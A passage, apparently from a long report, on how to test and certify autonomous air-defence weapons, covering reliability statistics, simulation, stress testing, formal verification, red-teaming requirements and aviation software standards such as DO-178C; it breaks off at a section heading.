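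Multiplying the three figures is valid only if the barriers fail independently, and a test of practical length may not reveal that they fail together. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system that takes a majority vote among three programs. Each program fails about once in 10,000 hours, but a shared weakness makes two of them fail together about once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Analysts who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

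Shared weaknesses are common. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written by different programmers, on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written by teams that never met tend to fail on the same ones. Testers at the base therefore need to try each barrier on the errors that got past the one before it.

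### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but the same airliners fly past the base every day, and software that labels one correctly on Monday will almost certainly do so on Tuesday. Suppose the 300,000 tracks come from 3,000 combinations of aircraft and route, and the software gives the same answer every time it sees a given combination. The test then contains 3,000 independent trials and supports a limit of about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times weaker than the testers thought.

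Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out what assessors can still claim when tests may be correlated. Assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but in some scenarios a record without failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. One plausible explanation is that testers would also see an unbroken run of passes if they had been repeating more or less the same test.

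Trials give no direct evidence about conditions they leave out. Trials held only in summer, for example, could miss a fault that makes the battery fire at one in 100 harmless tracks in snow. If 1% of the base's tracks occur in snow, that fault alone would cause an unintended engagement in one of every 10,000 tracks, ten times the limit. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

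Random trials also cannot measure the risk from an enemy, who can trigger a known weakness at will even if ordinary traffic does so only once in a million tracks.

Thirty years is also longer than one version of the software is likely to last. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the software version the claim covers. With two updates a year, each version at the base would meet about 5,000 tracks, enough to support a limit of roughly 1 in 1,700. Littlewood and Strigini explain why keeping earlier evidence is risky even after a small change. A bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and they saw no way to rule this out except by running the new version for a long time.

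### Reliability growth

Engineers normally fix faults as tests reveal them, so the failure rate changes during the test. Reliability growth models use the record of failures to estimate the rate the system has reached. The best-known military one, the Crow-AMSAA model, takes part of its name from the Army analysis office that developed it, and it appears in the Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook that programmes may follow but need not. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, an engineering reference page, gives the expected number of failures after a test of length T, and JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a guide to statistical software, gives the failure rate at that point:

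expected failures = λT^β

current failure rate = λβT^(β − 1)

λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. Failures become rarer if β is below 1, continue at the same rate if it equals 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1.

Suppose engineers run recorded tracks through the base's software, correct the cause of each false declaration, and find that the results fit the model with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5. The software makes 40 false declarations in the first 10,000 tracks and 80 in the first 40,000. Its average over the whole test is 1 in 500, but its current rate under the model is 0.4 × 0.5 / √40,000 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The average is higher because it includes tracks that the software processed before many of the fixes.

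This credit does not solve the problem of very low limits. In the example, halving the failure rate always quadruples the total number of tracks needed, because testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first and the rare ones remain. Reaching 1 in 100,000 with the software alone would take 400 million tracks. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system, where a nearly twelvefold increase in total testing time lengthened the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli fitted a different growth model to six experimental programs and extrapolated it to the aviation standard. Finding the last fault that had to be removed to meet that standard would have taken 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

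Crow-AMSAA also assumes that the trend will continue. The Department of Defense's 2025 test guidebook recommends growth curves for tracking measures such as incorrect decisions and loss of control in autonomous systems, but it warns that most models do not account for a changing environment. If the engineers at the base switched from summer recordings to winter ones, false declarations could rise sharply and the fitted curve would no longer predict them usefully. Growth curves are better for showing that a programme is falling behind than for proving that a weapon is safe.

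### Prior evidence

Testers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may have service records from an earlier model or results from a similar base. Bayesian methods combine this prior evidence with the new trials. Applied to tracks, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the chance of no failure in the next t tracks, after n tracks without one:

chance = ((b + n) / (b + n + t))^a

The numbers a and b describe the prior belief, which has an average failure rate of a / b. When a is 1, the prior evidence counts as b additional tracks without a failure. If assessors at the base can justify b = 100,000, they need 200,000 new tracks for 95% confidence instead of 300,000, which shortens the test by ten years.

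However, assessors with this prior already think the battery is 63% likely to meet the target before the first trial. The prior matters even more when the test is short. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, assessors want even odds that a program will run for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. They can reach that conclusion only if they gave it nearly even odds before the test. The calculation is correct, but almost all the confidence comes from the prior, so a reviewer should examine the reasons for it.

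Conservative Bayesian inference limits optimistic assumptions by having assessors state only what they can defend, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is below a certain figure, and then using the least favourable prior that fits. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that this could make the necessary testing of driverless cars feasible, provided that assessors already have fairly high confidence in the cars. Salako and Zhao found that without enough initial confidence, testing is futile, because even favourable results will eventually reduce an assessor's confidence that the system is reliable enough. They also found that each failure greatly increases the amount of testing required. Research on the approach continues, for example in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

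Strong prior evidence is hard to find for a new kind of interceptor drone with a learned classifier. Phalanx and Patriot have long records, but they use different software against different targets.

### Simulating the rare cases more often

Simulators can produce dangerous situations far more often than real traffic does. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each simulated case a weight:

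weight = frequency in real traffic / frequency in the simulation

Assume that one track in 10,000 at the base is a light aircraft landing with a dead radio, and that the battery would fire at one in 20 of them. These aircraft would cause one unintended engagement per 200,000 tracks, and testers watching real traffic would wait about 20 years to see one. In a simulation of 1,000 tracks, half of them such aircraft, the battery fires at about 25. Each counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, for a total of 0.005. Dividing by 1,000 tracks gives 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000, which matches the real rate.

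The method works only if the simulation covers every important way of failing. Suppose the battery would also fire at one in 20 helicopters flying in sleet. These helicopters make up one in 1,000 real tracks but only one in 100,000 simulated tracks. They would cause an unintended engagement in one in 20,000 real tracks, five times the limit. A simulation of 1,000 tracks will probably contain no such helicopter, so the estimate stays at 1 in 200,000, half the limit. If one does appear and the battery fires at it, that case has a weight of 100, and the estimate rises to 1 in 10.

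*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem "under-coverage". It can ruin an estimate even when the simulation produces many failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) cites earlier uses of the technique in autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance, and proposes an estimator with a guaranteed bound on its error after a finite number of samples. Such a guarantee covers only statistical error, not errors caused by a simulator that represents sleet badly or a wrong guess about how often helicopters fly in it.

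Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Testers might simulate 1,000 harmless tracks, keep the 10% with the highest hostile scores, generate variations of those and again keep the top 10%. Five such rounds take about 5,000 simulations and find the most hostile-looking 1 in 100,000 tracks. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines this idea with importance sampling for systems that have separate ways of failing. The search depends on scores rising gradually towards the firing threshold. Software often behaves less smoothly, as Littlewood and Strigini warn, and the search could miss a track whose score jumps from harmless to hostile when a single radar contact drops out.

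### Shadow operation

In shadow operation the battery tracks real traffic and makes all its decisions, but it cannot fire. Testers record every order to engage and check afterwards what the object was. Similarly, according to Kalra and Paddock, when a safety driver takes over a driverless car, its developers analyse the incident to work out what the car would have done and whether it would have crashed.

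This avoids several weaknesses of simulation, because the aircraft, weather, birds and radio faults are real. Many sites can also contribute at once. Fifty bases like the example would together record 500,000 tracks a year and reach 300,000 in about seven months. They would still need 1,200 years to record the 600 million tracks that the stricter limit requires.

Pooling the results assumes that the bases run the same software and that their traffic is similar enough to treat as one population. Even then, the result limits only the average failure rate across the bases. Each base sees about 6,000 tracks in those seven months, which on their own support a limit of 1 in 2,000, so a base with an unusual crop-sprayer nearby could have a failure rate far above the average without the test revealing it. A commander would still need some local shadow operation before unlocking the launchers.

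Shadow operation is less informative about the supervisors. If they know that the launchers are locked, they may veto less carefully or take longer to decide than they would with a drone approaching. It also leaves out everything that happens after launch, including late aborts and falling wreckage.

Running the software with the launchers locked provides even less evidence about missed engagements. Hostile drones are rare at most bases, and a base under attack will not leave its launchers locked unless something else is defending it. If the software correctly labelled all ten of the example base's hostile drones in a year, the zero-failure formula would support only the claim that it misses no more than 26% of hostile drones.

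## Simulation, range trials and tests against an adversary

Fifty bases could check the false-shot target in about seven months of shadow operation, but they would fire no interceptors in that time and few would encounter a hostile drone. Testers therefore combine several kinds of test. According to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, methods that can examine a great many situations simplify them, while the most realistic tests are slow, expensive and few. Testers use the simplified tests to decide which realistic ones are worth running, then use the realistic results to check the simplifications.

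### From recorded tracks to ordinary crews

The last column of this table gives examples of conditions that the example base might set before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves out | What lets the programme move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Wrong labels on recorded tracks and images | How the parts work together | Error rates within limits on data the developers have never seen |
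| Pure simulation | Failures in rare traffic and large raids | Anything missing from the model | No unexplained failures, and a list of doubtful cases to try for real |
| Real computer in a simulated world | Slow responses, overload, clock drift | Real echoes, weather and wear | Every decision on time, at full load and after days of running |
| Mixed live and virtual trials | How crews cope with a large raid | How the simulated targets would look to a real radar | Wrong shots and wrong vetoes within limits |
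| Range firings | Misses, late aborts, falling wreckage | Surprise, and most kinds of traffic | Results that match the simulation's predictions |
| Operational tests | Whether ordinary crews can use the system in realistic conditions | Very rare events, and a real enemy's choices | Enough evidence for a decision on fielding |

The reliability of a component test depends on its data. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, requires four separate data sets. Developers train the software on one, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It has no items in common with the others, includes unfamiliar examples and allows for faulty inputs. Without a separate set, a test can understate the software's error rate. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 test tracks come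 from aircraft that were also in the training data, and the software labels all of those correctly but mislabels 1% of the rest. It makes 40 errors, a rate of 0.4%, but the expected rate is 1% at a base where every aircraft is new to it.

In pure simulation, the people, aircraft and weapons exist only in software, and the simulation can run faster than real time. The guidebook refers to trying "trillions of scenarios" this way. Testers can repeat a scenario, such as ten drones flying past a crop-sprayer in sleet, as often as they like without endangering anyone.

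In the next stage, engineers run the same software on the battery's own computer, which may be slower than a development server. If the server classifies ten drones in 10 seconds but the battery's computer takes 15, the time for ten decisions falls from 30 seconds to 25. Engineers could also have found the Dhahran fault at this stage. If they had run Patriot's computer for 20 hours and then presented a simulated Scud, the range gate would have been off by half its width.

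Mixed trials put real crews and equipment into a partly simulated battle. At the example base, one real drone could fly towards the runway while a test computer adds nine simulated ones to the operators' screens. The operators then face a raid of ten drones for the cost of flying one. However, the nine simulated echoes come from a model, so the trial cannot show whether the radar would tell apart ten real drones flying close together. The launchers have to stay locked, because an interceptor fired at a simulated drone could hit a real aircraft.

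Testers can also try the software on cheaper substitutes before risking expensive hardware. The guidebook suggests working up from simulated physics and small drones to a modified fighter. This separates faults in the software from faults in a new airframe, although a substitute that turns or climbs differently may hide problems with the real aircraft.

In a range trial, testers script what the system encounters. A useful comparison from aviation is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tell them how to avoid it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the development of such systems, describes two major developmental flight tests of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. Engineers use tests of this kind to collect data for improving a system, not to prove that it meets its safety target. Range trials of interceptors have the same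 limit. Twenty successful firings might reveal how a seeker behaves against warm ground, but at 95% confidence they show only that the interceptor fails no more than 14% of the time.

In operational tests, ordinary users replace the specialists. The operational evaluation of ACAS Xa lasted nine months and covered flights across the United States. For weapons, the manual requires testers to find out whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. These checks are much closer to a supervisor's work than the questionnaires in Patriot's early assessments. But the results often arrive late, because the Pentagon has traditionally completed its initial operational tests on units from the first production run, when fundamental design changes are already expensive.

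### Choosing which cases to run

Even a fast simulator cannot try every combination of weather, traffic and faults. Changing one condition at a time misses faults that appear only when two conditions occur together. Suppose a helicopter gets a hostile score of 0.1 in normal conditions, 0.2 in sleet and 0.3 when its transponder is silent. Adding the two increases gives an expected score of 0.4 with both, but the simulator gives 0.9. The extra 0.5 is an interaction between the conditions, which testers can see only by running them together. Designed experiments vary several conditions at once in a planned pattern so that analysts can separate the effects of each condition and of selected interactions. According to the guidebook, Pentagon regulations require statistical methods of this kind.

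Combinatorial testing aims for coverage instead of estimates. Four yes-or-no conditions have 16 combinations. They form six pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, which makes 24 pair settings altogether. Five tests are enough to include all 24:

| Test | Sleet | Night | Silent transponder | Another aircraft crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
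| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of tests avoided grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair of settings. Pairwise tests may miss faults that occur only when three conditions combine. The five tests above include only 20 of the 32 possible settings of three conditions, and none of them has sleet by day with a working transponder. Each pair of settings also occurs only once or twice, so the tests would probably miss a fault that shows up in one flight in 20.

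Boundary search looks for the conditions under which the system's behaviour changes. If the software labels a light aircraft hostile at a height of 100 m and harmless at 500 m, testers can try 300 m, keep the half of the interval in which the label changes, and repeat. Seven runs narrow the interval from 400 m to about 3 m. Testers then know what height to use when they fly a real aircraft on the range. They would learn little from a flight at 2,000 m, where the software is almost certain to be right. The search can mislead if the label changes more than once, because it finds only one of the boundaries.

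### Searching for the likeliest failure

Many failures depend on a sequence of events, such as a turn just after a radar loses contact. The number of possible sequences grows with every second of the encounter, and nearly all of them end harmlessly. Adaptive stress testing uses an optimiser to search for the harmful ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS Xa while the Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system. ACAS X typically gives its instructions 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, so it works under much the same time pressure as the example base.

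The optimiser plays against the system in a simulator. At each step it chooses a disturbance, which in this study was how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. It then receives a reward:

reward at each step = log of the probability of that disturbance

reward at the end = a bonus for a near-collision, or otherwise minus the distance by which the aircraft missed

The miss distance guides the optimiser towards failures. The logarithms keep the search realistic, which matters because almost any system fails if the disturbances are strange enough. Adding the logs of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so with a large enough bonus for failure, the most probable sequence that ends in failure earns the highest total reward.

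Suppose the battery at the example base could fire at a helicopter in two ways. In the first, the helicopter's transponder drops out, the radar misses a contact and the pilot turns towards the runway. Each event has an independent chance of one in ten, so the chance of all three is one in 1,000. In the second, a one-in-100,000 radar fault makes the helicopter look like a missile. A successful search for the most likely failure would return the first sequence, even though it requires three events rather than one.

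The researchers could run the collision-avoidance software but could not read its internal state, so they controlled the seeds of the simulator's random numbers. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the optimiser could return to a promising point and try a different continuation.

Lee and colleagues counted a near-collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft case. The 18% and 25% are not accident rates, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble and the optimiser steered them towards worse outcomes.

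The causes of the failures were more useful than the count. Some occurred because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so an instruction to climb that was sensible when given sent the now-lower aircraft up towards the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same climb instruction and closed on one another without gaining any vertical separation, because the system coordinated aircraft in pairs and the pairwise messages conflicted. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Two batteries can fail in a similar way even if each chooses its targets sensibly.

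The researchers also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, and searched for encounters in which only one of the two failed. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best sequences for each.

| Search | Near-collisions among 27,000 sequences | Starting positions involved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

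In large random simulations, ACAS X also had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions, depending on the set of encounters. The 28 exceptions still matter to designers. ACAS X tends to give its instructions later, which cuts unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A comparison like this would be useful for the example base whenever its software changed, because it is a direct search for aircraft that the new version would shoot down but the old one would not.

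An unsuccessful search does not prove that there are no failures, since the optimiser may have missed one. The results also depend on the simulator's assumptions, which here were that sensors had no noise and pilots obeyed perfectly after a fixed delay. The simulator left out the early traffic warnings that make pilots more careful, so some of the failures are probably even rarer in reality than in the model. Noisy sensors might cause other failures that the search could not find.

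### What a proof can add

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a given range. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, has become a standard test case. *Reluplex* (2017) explains that the original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and that researchers trained neural networks to approximate the table in far less memory. Each of the 45 networks has 300 artificial neurons and takes five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance, angle and speed. It scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

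A proof is possible because these neurons are simple. Each outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. For any given pattern of which neurons output zero, the network is a linear formula that a computer can check exactly. With 300 neurons there could be 2^300 such patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, so verification programs rule out most of them in groups.

The networks were supposed to satisfy ten properties. *Vehicle* (2022) describes one: the network should still choose the safe response when a new collision threat appears, whatever it advised before. The third property forbids the advice "clear of conflict" in a range of situations where the other aircraft is ahead and approaching. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports two networks that violate this property, with a counterexample found in about 0.01 seconds for each. In *Traversing the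 Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), the search found violations of the third and fourth properties after searching only one linear region of a network, but needed up to 10,000 regions to find most violations of the second.

Proof and stress testing each cover cases that the other misses. A proof about an ACAS Xu network covers every input in its range, including those nobody thought to simulate, but it applies only to a single piece of advice, not to the next 40 seconds as two pilots respond. Adaptive stress testing follows the whole encounter but samples only some of the possibilities. Lee and colleagues note that exhaustive methods scale poorly to large systems, so engineers often have to verify a simplified model or only part of the system.

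For the example base, engineers might prove that the software never orders fire at a track with a valid friendly reply, since that rule involves a few well-defined inputs. They could not prove in the same way that it never orders fire at an air ambulance, because a camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers and nobody has defined mathematically which combinations of them show an air ambulance.

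### When a simulation can stand in for the range

Most of these methods depend on a simulator, so testers have to establish how far to trust it. They use it to predict the result of a range trial, run the trial, and compare the prediction with the result. If the two differ, the guidebook advises looking for a flaw in the model, fixing it and repeating the earlier simulations. It recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the average.

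The spread of detection distances can matter more than the average. Suppose a radar detects a small drone at 3,000 m on average in both the simulator and the range flights, but the standard deviation is 100 m in the simulator and 400 m in the flights. A detection two standard deviations short of the average happens at 2,800 m in the simulator, which leaves the operator 26 seconds to decide, but at 2,200 m in the flights, which leaves 14 seconds. Validating the simulator only on its average would miss these short warnings, when an operator is most likely to make a mistake.

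Even a good match between simulation and range trials holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Suppose the range flights were over dry, flat ground at heights of 100 to 300 m, and planners then use the simulator for drones flying at 20 m behind low hills. The simulator still predicts detection at 3,000 m, but the real radar does not detect the drone until 1,500 m. The drone arrives 30 seconds after that, and classification and the interceptor's flight take up all of that time. Running the simulation more times would reduce the statistical uncertainty in its results but would not correct this error.

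The validated region is also smaller than a list of tested conditions suggests. If the range trials included low flight only in clear weather and sleet only at high altitude, the simulation has not been checked for low flight in sleet. Pentagon rules require formal validation and accreditation of any simulation that supports an operational test, and the manual says this work should focus on how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its environment. A useful accreditation for the base would therefore state the heights, weather, terrain and drone types it covers, and planners would need new range data before going beyond them.

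*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices and describes the same problem more generally. Test evidence comes from a particular system, under particular conditions, at selected test points and with chosen measures. It supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as all four correspond to real use. The paper is about AI agents that use tools, keep a memory and pursue goals. These agents weaken the correspondence because an agent with a memory can change from week to week without a software update. The paper excludes rule-based systems and conventional machine learning, the technologies in most interceptor batteries, but the four comparisons are still a sensible check on any test. For example, a battery may pass on the system because its software has not changed, but fail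 on the test points because every test drone came from the same direction.

### Attacking the system on purpose

Red teams are groups that act as the enemy during a test. They add an opponent who wants the air-defence battery to fail, which none of the methods so far includes. They would examine the battery's sensors, communications and learned components.

The red team tests how the battery behaves when jamming or decoys degrade its sensor data, and when messages on its links arrive late, out of order, from a false source or not at all. It may be safer for the battery to report that its data are unreliable, withhold automatic fire and alert the operator than to keep shooting. That can be a good result as long as the enemy cannot use this response to switch off the defence at will.

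Manual 5000.101 requires survivability tests of learned components to include four kinds of attack. Poisoning corrupts the data used to train or test the software. Evasion deceives the software while it is in use. Interrogation involves querying a system to learn how it responds, and extraction involves retrieving information from it. Interrogation and extraction may do no damage by themselves, but they can help an attacker prepare poisoning or evasion.

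A red team's success rate matters less than how much time, inside knowledge and equipment the team needed, and whether the same attack still works after a fix, because an enemy can repeat any attack that worked. A red team's failure is weaker evidence than its success, since it may mean that the battery is robust, or that the team had too little time or made wrong assumptions about the enemy. The guidebook lists doubtful assumptions about the adversary among this method's limitations.

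### What American guidance asks for

The guidebook states that no single method produces enough evidence on its own, and its main recommendation is to combine them all in a cycle. Testers start with large batches of simple tests on single components, use the results to choose a few demanding cases, run those as realistically as possible, and then repeat with more of the system and a wider range of conditions. It also recommends involving the test team from the time officials write the requirements, since an untestable requirement is easiest to correct before anyone builds to it.

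Unlike the guidebook, which is advice, the manual is binding on the Pentagon's test organisations. Besides the withheld test data, it requires programmes to give testers access to the developers' training data and technical specifications. It also requires test organisations to help write contracts that secure access to the models themselves. Without those contract terms, a manufacturer could refuse access on the grounds that the data are its property.

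The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The department plans to extend it when test procedures for those techniques mature. For now, it covers a drone classifier trained on labelled images but not an interceptor that learned by trial and error how to chase a dodging drone. The interceptor would still need operational testing under the department's general rules.

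### How testing works in practice

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has found that Pentagon policies on weapon testing lag behind the approach the guidebook describes. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the policies with the practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and collecting users' opinions throughout. The policies mostly reflected these practices for software and urgent purchases, but largely did not for the two acquisition routes that account for most spending on weapons. GAO also found no evidence that the programmes it selected for closer study had put the practices into effect.

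One consequence is that faults are corrected slowly. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that, historically, programmes did not usually receive a test's findings until the final report was signed. Meanwhile, engineers could spend months building on a design that testers knew was faulty. GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

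The audit covered weapons of every kind, so it does not show how well the Pentagon tests autonomous defences. It also assessed whether policies promote faster development, not whether they improve safety. But GAO argues against blaming testers for delays, because tests often expose problems that began with unrealistic plans, and skipping the tests would leave those problems in the weapon.

The Pentagon has meanwhile reduced its capacity to oversee tests. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff of 94. In November 2025, he issued a further memorandum calling for less test oversight and simpler test requirements to field weapons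 faster. GAO had already sent its draft report to the department and did not assess the changes.

The office has fewer staff but must still by law approve the operational test plans of all major weapon programmes. The services' own test organisations run the trials, so a smaller staff at the office does not automatically make the tests worse. But those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons, and the cuts weaken an outside check just as the planned number of autonomous systems is rising. The remaining reviewers need to understand training data and simulation as well as guns and missiles.

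Reuters reported in August 2025 that two uncrewed boats, one made by Saronic and the other by BlackSea Technologies, had collided during a US Navy test off California the month before. One boat stalled, and the other ran into it and went over its deck. In an earlier test, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside software. Testing each program separately would be unlikely to reveal that communication fault.

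In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported failures involving Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons and the software that controls them. More than a dozen uncrewed boats using its software had stopped responding during a Navy exercise that May, a ground test had damaged the engine of its Fury jet drone, and a trial of its Anvil interceptor drone had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that it tests constantly and fails often by design, and that such setbacks are a normal part of developing weapons.

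This reply has considerable merit. A failure on a range does far less harm than one in service, and a company that never reported a failed test would probably be testing too gently. But the argument holds only if engineers find the cause and the failure does not return in later tests. Outsiders cannot judge that from a list of accidents. The argument also depends on the test itself being safe. The accidents that left a captain in the water and started a fire that spread over 22 acres show that the limits around a trial need as much attention as the weapon being tested.

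## What aviation certification asks of software and of machine learning

Before approving an airliner's software, civil regulators want evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked it, as well as successful tests. Aviation has worked this way since the 1980s, which makes its rules an obvious model for weapons whose software can kill. The rules suit the code that controls whether a battery may fire, but they are a poor fit for a trained network that identifies what the battery's sensors have detected.

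### From a failure to an assurance level

Four documents guide the development and safety assessment of an airliner. SAE International, an American standards body, publishes ARP4761A, which covers safety assessment, and ARP4754B, which covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. RTCA, another American standards body, publishes DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex electronic hardware such as custom chips. EUROCAE, their European counterpart, issues equivalent texts under its own numbers. None of the four is law, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), the latest guidance on using one of them, contains only recommendations. Most manufacturers still follow the four documents because regulators accept them as a way of showing that an aircraft meets the law.

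Engineers using ARP4761A list the ways in which each function could go wrong, either by stopping or by doing something nobody asked for. They call these failure conditions and rate each one by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. The rating sets a limit on probability, and ARP4754B uses it to assign an assurance level, which determines how strictly engineers must develop and check the function. These are the values for large airliners:

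| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people aboard | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
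| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. New designs had to do no worse, so all systems together could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit.

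The target for the example base is much looser. One unintended engagement in ten years is one in about 88,000 hours, more than 100 times the rate that regulators allow for all of an airliner's systems together. The limit of one in a billion hours would allow the base one unintended engagement in 114,000 years.

ARP4754B allows a lower level for some functions when a catastrophe requires two independent functions to go wrong. Designers may build one to level A and the other to a level as low as C, or both to level B. Suppose the battery could hit an airliner only if the classifier labelled it hostile and a separate lock on the landing corridor also failed. The lock could then be level A and the classifier level C, provided no single fault could defeat both.

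All of this depends on rating the severity correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a software function could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, partly because it expected pilots to recognise and counter it within seconds. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the function acted on false readings from a single sensor, and 346 people died. The software did what its requirements specified. Boeing's reliance on pilots was similar to the Army's earlier reliance on Patriot's operators.

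### Why software has no failure rate of its own

A software fault has no effect until a particular input triggers it, and then it usually produces the same wrong result every time. Because software does not wear out, how often it fails depends on how often those inputs occur, which can change with the route, season or sensor.

Testing cannot practically show that software fails no more than once in a billion hours, because showing this at 95% confidence requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. Engineers therefore calculate failure probabilities for the hardware, but for the software they show that they met the objectives DO-178C sets for its assurance level. DO-178C does not treat that level as a failure rate. Level D has 26 objectives. Level A has 71, and for 30 of them someone other than the author must do the checking.

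Nobody has proved that meeting 71 objectives makes software fail less than once in a billion hours. The main evidence is airliners' long service record, in which very few accidents came from code that departed from its requirements. Pilots and backup systems also contributed to that record, so it is not due to the process alone. Developers of a new kind of weapon would be using the process without a comparable service record.

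### What level A demands of one line of code

Suppose the software at the example base contains this rule:

fire if hostile AND in zone AND NOT inhibited

"In zone" means the track is inside the area where commanders allow fire, and "inhibited" means someone has locked the launchers. Under DO-178C, engineers must be able to trace the rule in both directions. They must be able to follow the requirement that a locked battery never fires to a more detailed software requirement, then to this line of code, and then to a test and its result. They must also be able to start from the line and find the requirement that justifies it.

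Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement, and one test in which the battery fires is enough. At level B, the tests must also produce both outcomes of each decision, so they need one case in which the battery fires and one in which it holds fire.

Two tests can still miss a serious mistake. Suppose a programmer types OR instead of the first AND, so that the battery fires at anything that is hostile or in the zone. Testing a hostile track in the zone and a harmless track outside it would give the correct results, "fire" and "hold", but the battery would also fire at every harmless aircraft in the zone.

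Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same:

| Test | Hostile | In zone | Inhibited | Correct result | What comparison with test 1 shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Fire | – |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Hold | The hostile label matters |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Hold | The zone matters |
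| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hold | The lock matters |

The OR mistake fails test 2. These four tests cover a rule with eight possible combinations, and the saving grows with the number of conditions. A rule with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but usually needs only about 11 tests.

Coverage shows which code the tests haven't run, so it can't detect code that is missing. If the programmer forgot the lock and wrote "fire if hostile AND in zone", three tests would fully cover that line without ever setting the lock. Traceability catches this mistake because the requirement for a lock has no code linked to it. Coverage is more useful for finding code that no requirement calls for. If a developer left in a test mode that ignores the lock, no test written from the requirements would run those lines, and the engineers would have to remove or justify them.

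Independent checking matters because a programmer who misunderstands a requirement will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding. For example, one who thinks "inhibited" applies only to automatic fire will not test whether the lock also stops a manual launch.

The testers set "hostile" to yes by hand, so these checks don't test whether the label is right. An air ambulance wrongly labelled hostile would meet the conditions of test 1.

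### Where a trained network breaks the chain

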